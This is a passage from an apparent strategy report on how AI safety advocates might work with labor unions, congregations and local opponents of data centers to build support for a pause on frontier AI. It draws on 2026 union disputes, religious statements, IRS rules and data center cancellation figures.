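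Their unions have acted on that interest. In March a coalition of 14 building trades unions announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers, and in April it announced a labor agreement for a large OpenAI and Oracle site in Michigan. Bomey (2026) reports in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that some trades later joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in an alliance to fight moratoriums on data center construction.

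In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would halt data center construction until federal safeguards exist. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) lists National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants among its supporters. Companies need data centers to train and run frontier AI, so the bill would indirectly slow its development, and these unions have backed something close to a pause. However, Arria's account of the campaigns against data centers is mostly about water, electricity bills, noise and air pollution, and a union could support the bill without having any view on whether humans might lose control of AI.

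AFL-CIO leaders would not support opposition to data center construction. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, argued in Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* that "we can build data centers responsibly" and that hospitals and universities need them. Don Slaiman, of the electricians' local in Virginia, told the *New York Times* that people should support data centers if they want to keep streaming movies and talking to chatbots. Tyler Turner, who leads a union of office workers, disagreed in the *Guardian*, saying that labor should unite against the construction because of the technology it makes possible. Arthur Wheaton, a labor scholar at Cornell, described the difficulty to Axios: "One loses, the other might gain."

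Seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data center built in their area, so the federation is passing up a popular cause to keep its members together. AI safety advocates face a similar choice, because if they join the neighbors fighting a data center, they will probably lose the electricians' support. A campaign to pause training of the most powerful systems doesn't threaten any particular building site, so it may be easier to raise in a regional labor council, although electricians could still conclude that a long pause would mean fewer orders.

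Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that the building trades could demand concessions on safety and jobs from AI companies, because public opposition leaves the companies dependent on the unions that build for them. Advocates could then ask electricians to support these demands instead of giving up their work. However, the deals the trades have announced concern training and construction, and a union that made such demands would risk a valuable contract for the sake of people outside the union.

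### Work with AI safety groups

Most of the visible cooperation between unions and AI safety groups has consisted of signing joint statements. In the spring of 2026, 40 organizations sent Congress a letter urging it to put workers at the center of federal AI law. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) prints the letter. The AFL-CIO, the AFT and unions of service, food and communications workers signed it. So did Encode AI, a youth group that campaigns on AI risks, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 open letter calling for a moratorium on training the largest AI systems, added its name after Congress received the letter.

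The letter is about discrimination, privacy, surveillance and economic security. It has no demand specific to frontier AI, so the AI safety groups were endorsing labor's agenda. The institute's late signature also suggests that it contributed little to the text. Signing the letter is weak evidence of a partnership, but it may be a sensible way to start one. Union officers have more reason to make time for an advocate who has supported their surveillance bill than for one whose first contact is a request for help with a treaty.

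The letter also asks Congress to let states pass stronger rules than the federal government's. AI safety advocates want this too, because SB 53, which regulates frontier AI developers, is a California law. In June, two members of Congress circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models, and labor leaders sharply criticized it, according to NOTUS. In doing so, they defended the kind of law that AI safety groups care about most, without having to agree with those groups about extinction risk.

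Cooperation has increased a little since then, through the October walkout and the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Among American unions, the AFT's leadership has moved furthest toward the AI safety groups' concerns, despite its close ties to AI companies.

### The teachers' union and the AI companies

Those ties go back to December 2023, when the AFL-CIO announced a partnership with Microsoft. The AFT also worked through that partnership. In July 2025, the AFT and its New York City affiliate opened a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It offers free training to all AFT members, starting with schoolteachers.

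The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, has defended the arrangement on practical grounds. "We know AI is here to stay," she told NOTUS, adding that its harms still had to be addressed. She also pointed out that union contracts can't protect the great majority of workers, who don't belong to a union, so labor also has to use legislation and education. Teachers were already encountering AI in their classrooms, and on this view they were better off with training that their own union helped shape.

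Many activists in the union disagreed. On September 17, 2025, representative bodies of the Los Angeles and San Francisco teachers' unions voted to oppose taking the money. The state council of the CFT (2025), the AFT's California affiliate, did the same in October, calling it a "massive conflict of interest" that would undermine members trying to keep untested AI out of their schools. In the MORE Caucus' *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025), two New York chapter leaders shared her aims but complained that the academy had opened with little input from ordinary members.

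The AFT won a concession from Microsoft while accepting its funding. In September 2026 the AFT (2026) announced a standard for AI in schools, negotiated with Microsoft over several months, with legally enforceable protections for students and staff. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objected that the union had made the deal with a company that funds its academy. The site is hostile to union leaders in general, but the conflict of interest it describes is real. A standard for classrooms also restricts Microsoft much less than a limit on frontier AI would.

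Weingarten's public statements changed later that month. She appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, and VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quotes her as writing that warnings of rogue AI agents that could "extinguish humanity" were no longer science fiction. On December 1, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier AI systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks. The pause would last until independent bodies had verified that enforceable safeguards were in place. She also wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities without meaningful human oversight.

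Weingarten argued, as AI safety advocates do, that people who build the systems are warning about them, that competition pushes every company to hurry, and that voluntary promises are not enough. She added that a collapse of the heavily indebted AI industry could damage her members' pensions. The statement counts against the idea that company money had bought the union's silence, since the pause would restrict the companies that pay for its academy. She also said that she was not walking away from companies willing to accept binding safeguards.

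Others could make the same move. In September Melissa Donnelly, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, called for a licensing system for AI and cited fears of losing control of it. Her article, *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control* (Donnelly, 2026), is one of the few examples from outside the United States. Licensing is a weaker demand than a pause, but she made it on behalf of the whole Australian union movement.

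Weingarten made the call for a pause in her own name ("I am calling"), and the AFT had not adopted it. The resolution its delegates adopted in July supports regulation, human oversight and the union's AI academy, but does not mention a pause on frontier AI. Over the summer she had also declined to support a national moratorium on data centers. Other union leaders may be able to accept her combination of a pause on frontier AI and no moratorium on data centers, because it asks for limits on the dangerous systems without a conflict with the building trades over construction sites.

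An AI safety group would do better to help teachers who agree with her raise the question in their own locals than to treat her statement as a union endorsement and stop there. At a local meeting, a member can ask why they are discussing superintelligence when the district is about to cut twelve jobs. If the local votes for a pause after that debate, it can send a resolution to the next national convention, in 2028, and send the teachers who spoke in favor to meet its congresswoman.

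## Organizing in churches

Like a union branch, a congregation offers organizers a building, a regular meeting and leaders whom members trust. It has no employer to bargain with, so nobody expects it to limit its campaigns to workplace issues. Religious leaders have issued statements on AI since at least 2019, and AI safety groups have recently started writing materials for pastors and imams. Those groups could also learn from a kind of political organizing that American churches have practiced for decades.

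### How congregation-based organizing works

In congregation-based organizing, members of churches, synagogues or mosques choose a shared problem and jointly press officials to fix it. The best-known American network of this kind is the Industrial Areas Foundation, which Saul Alinsky founded in Chicago in 1940. Its local affiliates recruit whole institutions, many of them congregations.

Organizing in a church starts with one-to-one meetings. An organizer sits down with a member for about half an hour and, without pitching a cause, asks what worries him, what he has tried to do about it and whom he talks to. She wants to know what would get him out of the house on a weeknight, and whether other people would come if he asked them.

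A team of members then takes over. For a few months, the team holds more one-to-ones and small meetings in people's homes, where members name their concerns. The team picks a concern that many people share and turns it into a request that a particular official could grant. If the concern is high rents, the request might be for a sum of money in the city budget. Finally, the congregations invite the official to a meeting with several hundred voters. A few members describe what the problem has done to their families, and the chair asks the official in front of everyone whether he will agree to the request. If he agrees but doesn't act, the team goes back to him.

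A campaign in Baltimore shows why the listening matters. In the early 1990s, churches in BUILD, the foundation's affiliate there, learned from talking to people at their soup kitchens that many of them had jobs. An outsider who hadn't talked to them might have raised money for more food. BUILD and a public employees' union instead campaigned for higher pay at companies with city contracts, and in 1994 the city passed what historians usually call the first modern living wage law.

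AI safety advocates would find this order of work awkward, because they already know what they want the congregation to worry about. In a hypothetical parish, eight team members might each hold three half-hour one-to-ones a week for ten weeks. That makes 240 conversations and 120 hours of volunteer time before the work is visible outside the parish. Some parishioners would probably bring up AI, because a daughter talks to a chatbot at night or a son can't find his first office job. Few would bring up losing control of superintelligent systems. An advocate on the team could steer the conversations toward that danger, but the team would no longer be listening, and people who came to talk about rent would notice. She would do better to offer an evening on AI to the parishioners who mentioned it, and to accept that the parish may still choose to work on rent.

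The public meeting also works best with officials who can grant the request themselves. A mayor can put money in a budget but can't pause frontier AI. A congregation could ask its member of Congress to sponsor a bill, which is a clear yes-or-no question, but gaining one supporter among 435 representatives is a much smaller win for the people who attend than having their request granted.

### A megachurch in Cincinnati

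In 2016 Cincinnati voted on Issue 44, a property tax increase to make preschool affordable for every child. It passed by 24 percentage points, the largest margin for any new education tax in the city's history, according to Faith in Action, a national network of faith-based organizers. Hahrie Han, the political scientist who had compared strong and weak chapters of national associations, went there to find out why. She told The Ink that she kept hearing about hundreds of volunteers from one evangelical church, Black and white and unusually young.

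The church was Crossroads, which draws about 20,000 people on a Sunday and is mostly white and fairly conservative. That year it had started Undivided, a six-week program on race. According to The Forge, a magazine about organizing, 1,200 people joined the first round, in groups of six to eight with two facilitators each. That means 150 to 200 groups and 300 to 400 facilitators. Very few congregations could find that many people able to lead a discussion on such a difficult subject.

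Crossroads then joined the AMOS Project, a local faith-based group, in the campaign for the tax. Chuck Mingo, a Crossroads pastor, appeared in a television commercial. Troy Jackson, who led AMOS at the time, told Religion News Service (2020) that congregations rarely mobilize this way on a political issue.

Han and Arora (2022) found in *Igniting Change* that people who took part in Undivided felt more able to make a difference, had a stronger sense of community, and were more committed to seeing things from the viewpoint of people of other races. They were also more likely to take meaningful action. Most anti-racism efforts in white evangelical churches start by trying to reduce prejudice, and they often fail. Undivided was aimed at people already open to acting, and Han and Arora argue that it worked by building relationships between them across racial lines.

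People chose to enroll, so some of them might have become more active anyway. The study also measured participants, not votes, so it can't show how much of the 24-point margin came from Crossroads. With a margin that large, the measure might well have passed without the church. The evidence is stronger that a church program can accompany more political activity among members who were already partly ready for it. An AI group could copy that approach by gathering parishioners who already worry about AI for six weeks and giving them something to do at the end, and it could approach skeptics later. It would lack some of Undivided's advantages, since everyone in Cincinnati knew what preschool was and the request came from a popular pastor.

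Undivided later became an independent nonprofit and spread to other megachurches. The Stone Center (2024) reports that Han still describes the work as "fragile." In 2022 Crossroads caused controversy by inviting a speaker who had made homophobic and transphobic remarks. An AI safety group that works closely with a church may likewise have to explain the church's actions on other issues to its other supporters.

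### What religious bodies have said about AI

Pope Leo XIV has made AI a major subject of his papacy. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he chose his name partly after Leo XIII, who wrote about workers during the industrial revolution, because AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour." The next month he said he was concerned about AI's effects on children's intellectual development. His 2026 encyclical (a formal papal letter on Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, discusses who shapes AI. In passages quoted in the Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'*, Leo writes that technology isn't evil in itself but can't be neutral either, since it reflects the people who "devise, finance, regulate, and use it." He asks people to build for the common good and to "remain human."

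Leo's concern about power in a few hands gives Catholics and AI safety advocates a good place to start talking. But the advocates also worry that a capable enough system would not serve even the people who financed it. *Antiqua et Nova*, an earlier Vatican document from January 2025, comes closer to this worry when it mentions researchers' fear that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival and calls for serious attention to it. The passage is about war, and most of the document deals with dignity, work, education and human relationships.

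The policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI in 2019. The Baptist Paper calls it the first faith-based statement on AI ethics. In 2023 delegates passed a resolution asking for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI. The resolution also held that "God alone has the power to create life," according to the Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), from a group of Southern Baptist leaders, advises ministers to seek wisdom, defend human dignity, oppose deception and keep people's trust. These documents mainly address what a human being is and how Christians should use AI.

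Two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, came closer to the AI safety position in a 2025 letter to President Trump. They wrote of "potential peril especially as we approach artificial general intelligence," meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Moore had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at his 2017 inauguration. TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* notes that representatives of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, shared the letter with journalists. Because the group helped at least to publicize the letter, it is weaker evidence that evangelicals reached this concern on their own.

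Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Vatican-sponsored Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2023, and Buddhist, Hindu and other religious leaders followed at a meeting in Hiroshima in 2024. Its principles are that AI should be transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. None of them is specifically about losing control of AI, and they are so broad that they give little idea of how a rabbi or an imam would explain the subject to a congregation.

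Some religious bodies have also joined political appeals such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. But a congregation can follow most of the advice above without involving a politician. It can adopt a policy on sermons drafted with chatbots, or answer the encyclical's call for "digital sobriety" by putting phones away at dinner. A pause on frontier AI needs governments to act, so an organizer still has to persuade members that their belief in human dignity is a reason to write to Congress.

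### Reaching people in the pews

The Future of Life Institute is involved in much of the outreach to religious groups. It argues that powerful people in AI either reject the idea of God or think that humans can build one, and that such "extremely unrepresentative beliefs" are guiding decisions that affect everyone. It also values religions for their "unmatched experience and reach in organising communities." *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes a small gathering on the encyclical that the institute's religion project held in Washington in June 2026. The guests were computer scientists, policy specialists and leaders from several faiths.

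The institute is also paying the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, and the nonprofit AI and Faith to write curricula that pastors, imams and religious teachers can use with ordinary congregations. AI and Faith's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* describes discussion guides, short videos and reading lists, with pilots planned in Southern California churches and in mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. By March 2026, thirteen experts were advising the project, but the materials had not yet come out, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026). The materials will cover truth and justice as well as the safety of rapidly advancing technologies, so a class could discuss losing control of AI or spend all its time on deepfakes.

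The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, approaches pastors directly. Its project Faith Leaders for Secure AI offers a handbook with sample policies, sermon ideas and a benediction, as well as a study course for small groups. The project scheduled an opening video call, which anyone could join, for 11 a.m. Eastern time on a Tuesday in June 2026, when pastors are often free but most of their members are at work.

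A Vatican department has issued a pastoral proposal on the encyclical for Catholic parishes. Like the AI safety groups' handbooks and courses, it gives congregations material to use, but a pastor may never open it. Figures on how many people have attended church events about AI, or did anything afterwards, are hard to find. A group running a six-week course could easily collect some by asking participants what they have done about AI, once before the first session and again three months after the last. The people running these projects also choose the subject before listening to church members, so their work is closer to adult education than to BUILD's organizing in Baltimore.

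AI companies also want to meet religious leaders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Anthropic as the most assertive, at least in public. Brian Boyd, the Future of Life Institute's liaison to American religious groups, told the paper that he saw "some aspect of PR" in the outreach but also sincere questions from some people at the companies. Other safety advocates were more critical, and one called the meetings a distraction "at best." A pastor might leave such a meeting better informed, or more reluctant to criticize the company. The teachers' union has had the same argument over its AI academy.

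### Where advocates and believers may disagree

Surveys of effective altruists, who started much of AI safety advocacy, have repeatedly found that a large majority are not religious. A secular group therefore has few contacts who can introduce it to a congregation. A volunteer who asks for ten minutes after the service may also not realize that a church council decides who speaks, or that the most influential member runs the food pantry. The few religious people already in an AI safety group would be the obvious ones to send.

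Believers may also disagree with advocates about what is at stake. Some Christians hold that God has already settled how history will end, and find it presumptuous to suggest that a computer program could end it sooner. Others may object to superintelligence as an idol, or as an attempt to make what only God should make. They could oppose it more firmly than people whose opposition rests on an estimate of extinction risk.

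A congregation that opposes superintelligence on religious grounds would be a useful ally for PauseAI until a pause began to work. The congregation would have no reason to accept the proof of safety that PauseAI would require before ending the pause, however good that proof. The two could campaign for the same bill for years, but they should discuss this difference early so that neither feels tricked later.

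### American tax law and the fear of division

A pastor may worry that the church will lose its tax exemption if it does political work. American law lets churches do a good deal of work on issues but almost none for candidates. According to a 2015 guide for religious organizations from the IRS, the federal tax agency, a church may lobby as long as lobbying isn't a "substantial part" of its activities. The guide gives no percentage, and the agency weighs all the circumstances, including money spent and the time of staff and volunteers. Other religious nonprofits can choose a test based only on spending, with a limit that depends on their size and never exceeds $1 million. Churches can't use that test, so a separate religious nonprofit working on AI could know more exactly how much lobbying it may do.

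| What a church might do | How the rules treat it |
|---|---|
| Hold a class on the risks of frontier AI | Education, not lobbying |
| Urge members to write to Congress for a pause bill | Lobbying, legal in small amounts |
| Ask Congress for a resolution in favor of a treaty | Lobbying, legal in small amounts |
| Ask the president to open treaty talks | Not lobbying, because the president is not a legislature |
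| Host a nonpartisan forum for candidates | Legal |
| Endorse a candidate in a sermon or church newsletter | Forbidden |

The ban on endorsements, known as the Johnson Amendment, is now in dispute. Two churches and two religious nonprofits sued over it in 2024, and the Trump administration later agreed to a settlement that would have stopped the IRS from enforcing it against the two churches. A federal judge dismissed the case on March 31, 2026, without deciding whether the ban is constitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026). Three days later, the U.S. Department of the Treasury promised new guidance in *Treasury and IRS to Provide Guidance to Religious Organizations* (2026). The government holds that the ban doesn't cover what a house of worship tells its own congregation about matters of faith in connection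 with services. In September the Justice Department asked an appeals court to revive the case, according to da Silva's *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB's Johnson Amendment Case* (2026), and the appeal was still pending at the end of that month.

The ban therefore remains law, though the IRS has seldom enforced it against churches. In a 2008 protest, pastors at more than thirty churches preached about candidates. The agency investigated one of the churches and soon dropped the matter. The dispute doesn't affect the limit on lobbying, which matters more to a church that wants a law on AI.

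Organizers should still be careful about holding a public meeting with an official who is about to stand for reelection. The IRS considers whether a church names a candidate, praises or criticizes his position, speaks close to the vote, and addresses an issue that divides the candidates. If Humans in Control makes AI an issue that divides the candidates in the 2028 presidential election, a church will take a bigger risk by speaking about AI that October than it does now. A church that had been speaking about AI for two years would be in a better position, because the IRS also considers whether a message belongs to a continuing series unconnected to the election.

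Most pastors probably hold back from politics for reasons other than the law. Christianity Daily's *More Than 9 in 10 Protestant Pastors Reject Political Endorsements* reports an October 2026 survey in which 93 percent of Protestant pastors would not endorse a candidate from the pulpit even if their church's tax exemption were safe. The Pew Research Center's *Most Americans think churches should not endorse political candidates*, from April, reports that 79 percent of adults also opposed church endorsements. The National Catholic Reporter notes that 66 percent in the same survey wanted houses of worship to keep out of political matters altogether. Pew's sample includes people who never go to church, so the share of churchgoers who would object may be lower. A pastor who has spent ten years keeping Republicans and Democrats in the same congregation might still hesitate to preach on a bill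 in Congress.

AI may be easier to raise than most political subjects, since both the pope and evangelical allies of President Trump have warned about it. In a survey that The Baptist Paper reported, about six in ten Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, though that is far from worrying about extinction. Clergy have sometimes risked division over a danger this large, as many Catholic bishops did over nuclear weapons in the 1980s. A pastor who isn't ready to do that can let a parishioner run a Wednesday evening class on AI in the church hall. The tax rules allow this, and it commits nobody else. If twelve people come and four want to keep meeting, the parishioner can start building a team with them.

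## Town halls and local government meetings

Anyone can attend a city council meeting, whereas an organizer usually needs an introduction to speak to a union branch or a parish. But most people at a council meeting have come about one agenda item and may never meet again. In 2026 Americans filled such meetings to oppose data centers. AI safety advocates disagree about how much this opposition can help their cause.

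### Three kinds of public meeting

Americans use similar names for meetings that work differently. At a town hall, a legislator answers voters' questions. At a public hearing, a city council, county commission or planning board listens to residents before it votes. At a town meeting, found mostly in New England, residents themselves vote, as people elsewhere do on a local ballot question.

| Meeting | Who sets the agenda | What a participant can ask for | What the meeting can decide |
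|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator's town hall | The legislator and her staff | A public promise, such as sponsoring a bill | Nothing on the spot |
| Hearing before a local board | The board and its staff, often because a developer has applied for something | A refusal, conditions on a permit, or a moratorium | Land use, permits and sometimes water or power |
| Town meeting or ballot question | Local officials, or residents with a petition | A yes or no from the voters | Binding local rules in some cases, advice in others |

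A legislator can pick friendly questions at a town hall or hold it by phone, but voters still get an answer in front of their neighbors and local reporters. Asking whether she will sponsor a bill to pause frontier AI is harder to evade than asking what she thinks about AI, because any answer other than yes will sound like no.

AI safety groups have put more work into private meetings than public ones. PauseAI US planned a four-day conference in Washington for April 2026, where volunteers would learn to lobby and then visit the offices of their own representative and senators. Staff can go into detail in private, but they can also make vague promises there with little consequence. A volunteer who receives such a promise could ask the legislator to repeat it at the next town hall.

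Residents at a public hearing usually get two or three minutes each. The board's rules let it refuse a developer only for certain reasons, such as traffic, noise or strain on water pipes. If it refuses for another reason, the developer may win in court. A resident who uses all her time to talk about human extinction could persuade every board member without giving them a permitted reason to refuse.

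At an open town meeting, every registered voter who attends can debate, amend and vote on binding and nonbinding items (Town of Brattleboro, Vermont, *Open Town Meeting is April 11*, 2026). Vermont voters can also petition to put a question on the agenda. In March 2026, Royalton voters approved a citizens' call for a five-year moratorium on data centers for AI or cryptocurrency (VTDigger, 2026). The vote was nonbinding, so the town's elected board did not have to enforce it. The town administrator told Valley News that the question was whether voters would like the town plan changed.

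A ballot question can have more force. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a city of about 12,000, voted roughly two to one to require officials to get their permission before approving any future data center or giving it tax incentives. Reed (2026) called the referendum the first of its kind.

### How large the opposition to data centers is

Three organizations count delayed or cancelled data center projects, but they use different criteria. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts both delays and cancellations. Its summary *Q1 2026* (2026) covers January to March, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's figures for April to June. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts projects stopped by community opposition, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations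 in Q3 doubled* (2026). The energy news site Heatmap counts cancellations that followed sustained local opposition, and published its totals in *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
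| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, in Johnson | July to September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | January to September | Canceled | Not given | At least $260 billion |

The rows can't be added together, because the same project can appear in more than one. For July to September, Heatmap's figure is about $130 billion, twice Relae's. Heatmap thinks even its own figure is too low, since only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned spending. It also found that about half of the projects that faced local backlash in 2026 were canceled.

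Factors other than opposition may have contributed to some cancellations. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due in 2026 would be late, and lists power shortages and permit problems among the reasons. Still, local governments made the final decision in most of Relae's cases. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that seven of the 16 projects ended in a formal denial, four in a zoning ban, and five in withdrawal by the developer.

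Fortune (2026) reported on June 16 that the number of opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. TechSpot reported only 843 at the next count, with groups in every state except Hawaii. Most places with a large proposal may already have had a group by then.

Polls also show broad opposition. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and 48 percent strongly opposed one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found lower opposition, 61 percent in a survey of 1,320 adults that ended in July, up from 49 percent in March. On November 3, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, and only one town sided with the data centers, according to press reports in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026)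 lists questions ranging from outright bans and megawatt limits to advisory votes.

### Seattle and Ypsilanti

Seattle's campaign took two months. On April 10, 2026, news broke that four companies had approached Seattle City Light, the city's electric utility, about building five large data centers. Together the data centers would have used a third as much power as the whole city already did. Opponents organized a letter-writing drive and got more than 50 organizations to endorse a pause. Two of the companies dropped their plans while the letters were still arriving.

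More than 98,000 residents wrote to Seattle's council and mayor, according to an article by supporters in Common Dreams. That would be about one in eight people in the city, so the figure may count some people twice or include people who live elsewhere. Mayor Katie Wilson backed a ban early on. On June 9 the council voted 9–0 to impose a one-year moratorium on new large data centers and to study their effects, according to The Seattle Times' *Seattle passes moratorium on new data centers amid national backlash* (2026).

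Seattle had advantages that many places lack. The city owns its utility, the mayor agreed with the campaign, and the companies had only begun to ask about electricity. These advantages make it hard to tell how much the letters helped. The companies can also return when the moratorium ends.

*Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, an In These Times article by two activists, one of them a local opponent, describes a two-year fight in Ypsilanti, Michigan, against a data center that the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory want for nuclear weapons research. In August 2026 the local trustees unanimously passed a six-month moratorium on large expansions of electrical equipment. The water board said it would refuse to supply data centers for up to a year, and in September the city council gave preliminary approval to its own 60-day moratorium.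 The university confirmed that it would build anyway. State universities in Michigan are largely exempt from local zoning, which is probably why the local boards tried to restrict electrical equipment and water instead.

### Whether stopping data centers makes AI safer

A local board controls land and utilities but has no say over what a company trains. Denver's planned moratorium, for example, would let officials review land, energy and water use, zoning and the cost to electricity customers, according to Gizmodo. An advocate who wants more time might welcome every canceled data center, because frontier AI depends on them, but a developer that brings its own power supply and a quieter cooling system may satisfy the board, and the company can then train the same model.

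A company can also move a blocked project to another town. Suppose it needs one data center and is considering four towns. If each town independently has a one-in-two chance of blocking it, the chance that all four do is (1/2)⁴, or one in sixteen. The company would probably lose some months and some money, but it would get its data center. It could also choose how to cope with the delay, perhaps by limiting free use of its chatbot while it continues training.

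Statewide rules would change this calculation, because they could rule out all four towns at once. According to Data Center Watch, legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of passing a ban. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found governments acting before any developer had applied, and cites New York's statewide moratorium on the largest new data centers. Even a national moratorium might push some construction abroad, though similar campaigns have begun in Europe, Australia and South Africa, according to TechSpot.

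Heatmap compares its $260 billion in canceled projects with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to invest in 2026. The share of AI development that local opposition has slowed is probably much smaller than the ratio of those two numbers, because the canceled projects would have spread their spending over several years and developers sometimes propose more sites than they mean to build on.

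Most opponents also have other concerns. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI among voters' concerns in November. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organizers had fought over these issues for years. Some voters objected to the use of public money. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a Texas organizer who said that rural voters saw "the same people who are closing our schools" giving billions to data centers.

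The Annenberg surveys offer a rough test of whether this anger spreads to AI in general. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, while the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent. That share was already high and had less room to grow, but the result gives advocates no reason to expect that people fighting a data center over water will come to demand a pause unless advocates do more work.

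Fortune (2026) reported on June 22 that only 8 percent of Americans who oppose data centers live near one. Some of the others may object because they dislike the AI industry, and they might be open to a conversation about frontier AI. The figure is only weak evidence of that motive, since most Americans live far from a data center, whatever their opinion of them.

Some politicians already connect the two subjects. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said in a speech that the national moratorium she and Bernie Sanders proposed should last until there was a framework for "the existential harm AI poses to our society" (quoted in vanden Heuvel, 2026). The Nation (2026) reported that Sanders wants to "give democracy a chance to catch up" and that conservative critics accused him of "AI doomerism." A national moratorium would slow frontier AI far more than one county's refusal would, but the building trades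 would fight it because they want the construction work.

Advocates may gain more from the people who organize against data centers than from the cancellations. Hayes (2026), in *How Communities Are Fighting AI Data Centers and Winning*, interviewed Saul Levin, who began calling people in his home state of Michigan because he was worried about its water. At first, few knew what he was talking about. Later, some called back to say they had the same problem and to ask what he had learned. They had become interested because a company had come to their town, and they may lose interest when it leaves. An advocate who wants to recruit the woman who got 60 neighbors to a hearing should talk with her during the fight and ask whether she'd like to keep her group together afterwards.

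### Whether to correct residents' claims

An advocate who joins such a fight will eventually hear a neighbor say something untrue, often about water. Some people close to the AI safety movement favor correcting such claims. Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington, argued in 2025 that most fears about AI's water use were badly exaggerated. He also found that a prominent book about OpenAI had overstated one planned data center's water use about a thousandfold because of a unit error. The book's author corrected the figure.

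The forum proposal, by contrast, warns that correcting neighbors can alienate them. Experiments suggest that environmental harms move people to act more than the risk of extinction does, so advocates may also be tempted to repeat the water argument without believing it.

That would be a mistake even if it worked for a while. Advocates need legislators to believe them about a danger nobody can see yet, and a reporter who catches them repeating a false number about water has good reason to doubt them about extinction. Residents who learned that their new ally never cared about the water would also have reason to feel used.

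An advocate who tries to correct a neighbor about data centers' water use may also be wrong. Even if data centers use a tiny share of the country's water, one of them can strain the wells of a dry county. The amount also depends on the cooling system. Operators promote closed-loop designs, which reuse their water, but critics reply that even these can put pressure on local supplies when the site is large enough. The developer's application and the water utility's records might settle that argument, but a national average can't.

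It therefore makes sense to check the figure with the neighbor before the hearing rather than contradict her afterward. A developer's lawyer will look for mistakes in residents' testimony, and a board that relies on a false number may lose in court. Helping her with the utility's records strengthens her testimony and treats her as someone who can handle the facts. If the true number is small, she can drop the point and talk about noise.

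### The nuclear freeze

Local votes have helped build a national movement against a threat to human survival before. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race." She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Lovely (2026) quotes her reasons in *Freeze AI!*, an article on the movement's lessons for AI. Forsberg thought most people avoided campaigns against a single weapon because those campaigns involved technical arguments and asked only one side to give something up.

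Randy Kehler, who had resisted the Vietnam draft, and other peace activists put the idea on the ballot that November in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. The measure won 59 percent of the vote. Ronald Reagan, who wanted a large arms buildup, carried the same districts, according to Lovely. The result did not bind the U.S. or Soviet government, but it gave the organizers evidence that the idea appealed to people outside the peace movement.

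By 1983, more than 300 city councils and more than 400 New England town meetings had endorsed a nuclear weapons freeze. In 1982, about a third of the American electorate had a freeze question on the ballot, and the questions passed almost everywhere. California approved its question with only 52 percent of the vote, and Arizona voters rejected theirs.

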